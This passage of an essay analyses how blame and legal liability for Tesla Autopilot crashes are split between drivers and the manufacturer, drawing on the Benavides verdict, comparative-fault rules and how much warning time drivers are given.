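A 33% share would be enough to change the manufacturer's choice in the two-second example, where the break-even share is 20%. But the verdict may not be typical. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, whereas Benavides was a bystander. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, so the manufacturer would bear none of the cost even if the jury divided the responsibility in the same way.

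Blame tends to fall on whoever could have acted last. That is nearly always the person in the driver's seat, because the designers made their decisions months or years earlier. Sometimes this is fair. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The Benavides jury also considered what Tesla could have done before the journey began, and still gave McGee the larger share of the blame.

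A driver's ability to act also depends on how much notice they get. If prepared drivers fail in 1% of difficult cases and drivers with two seconds' notice fail in 10%, then adequate notice would have prevented nine out of ten failures that follow a two-second warning. Drivers make those mistakes because of a warning time the designer chose.
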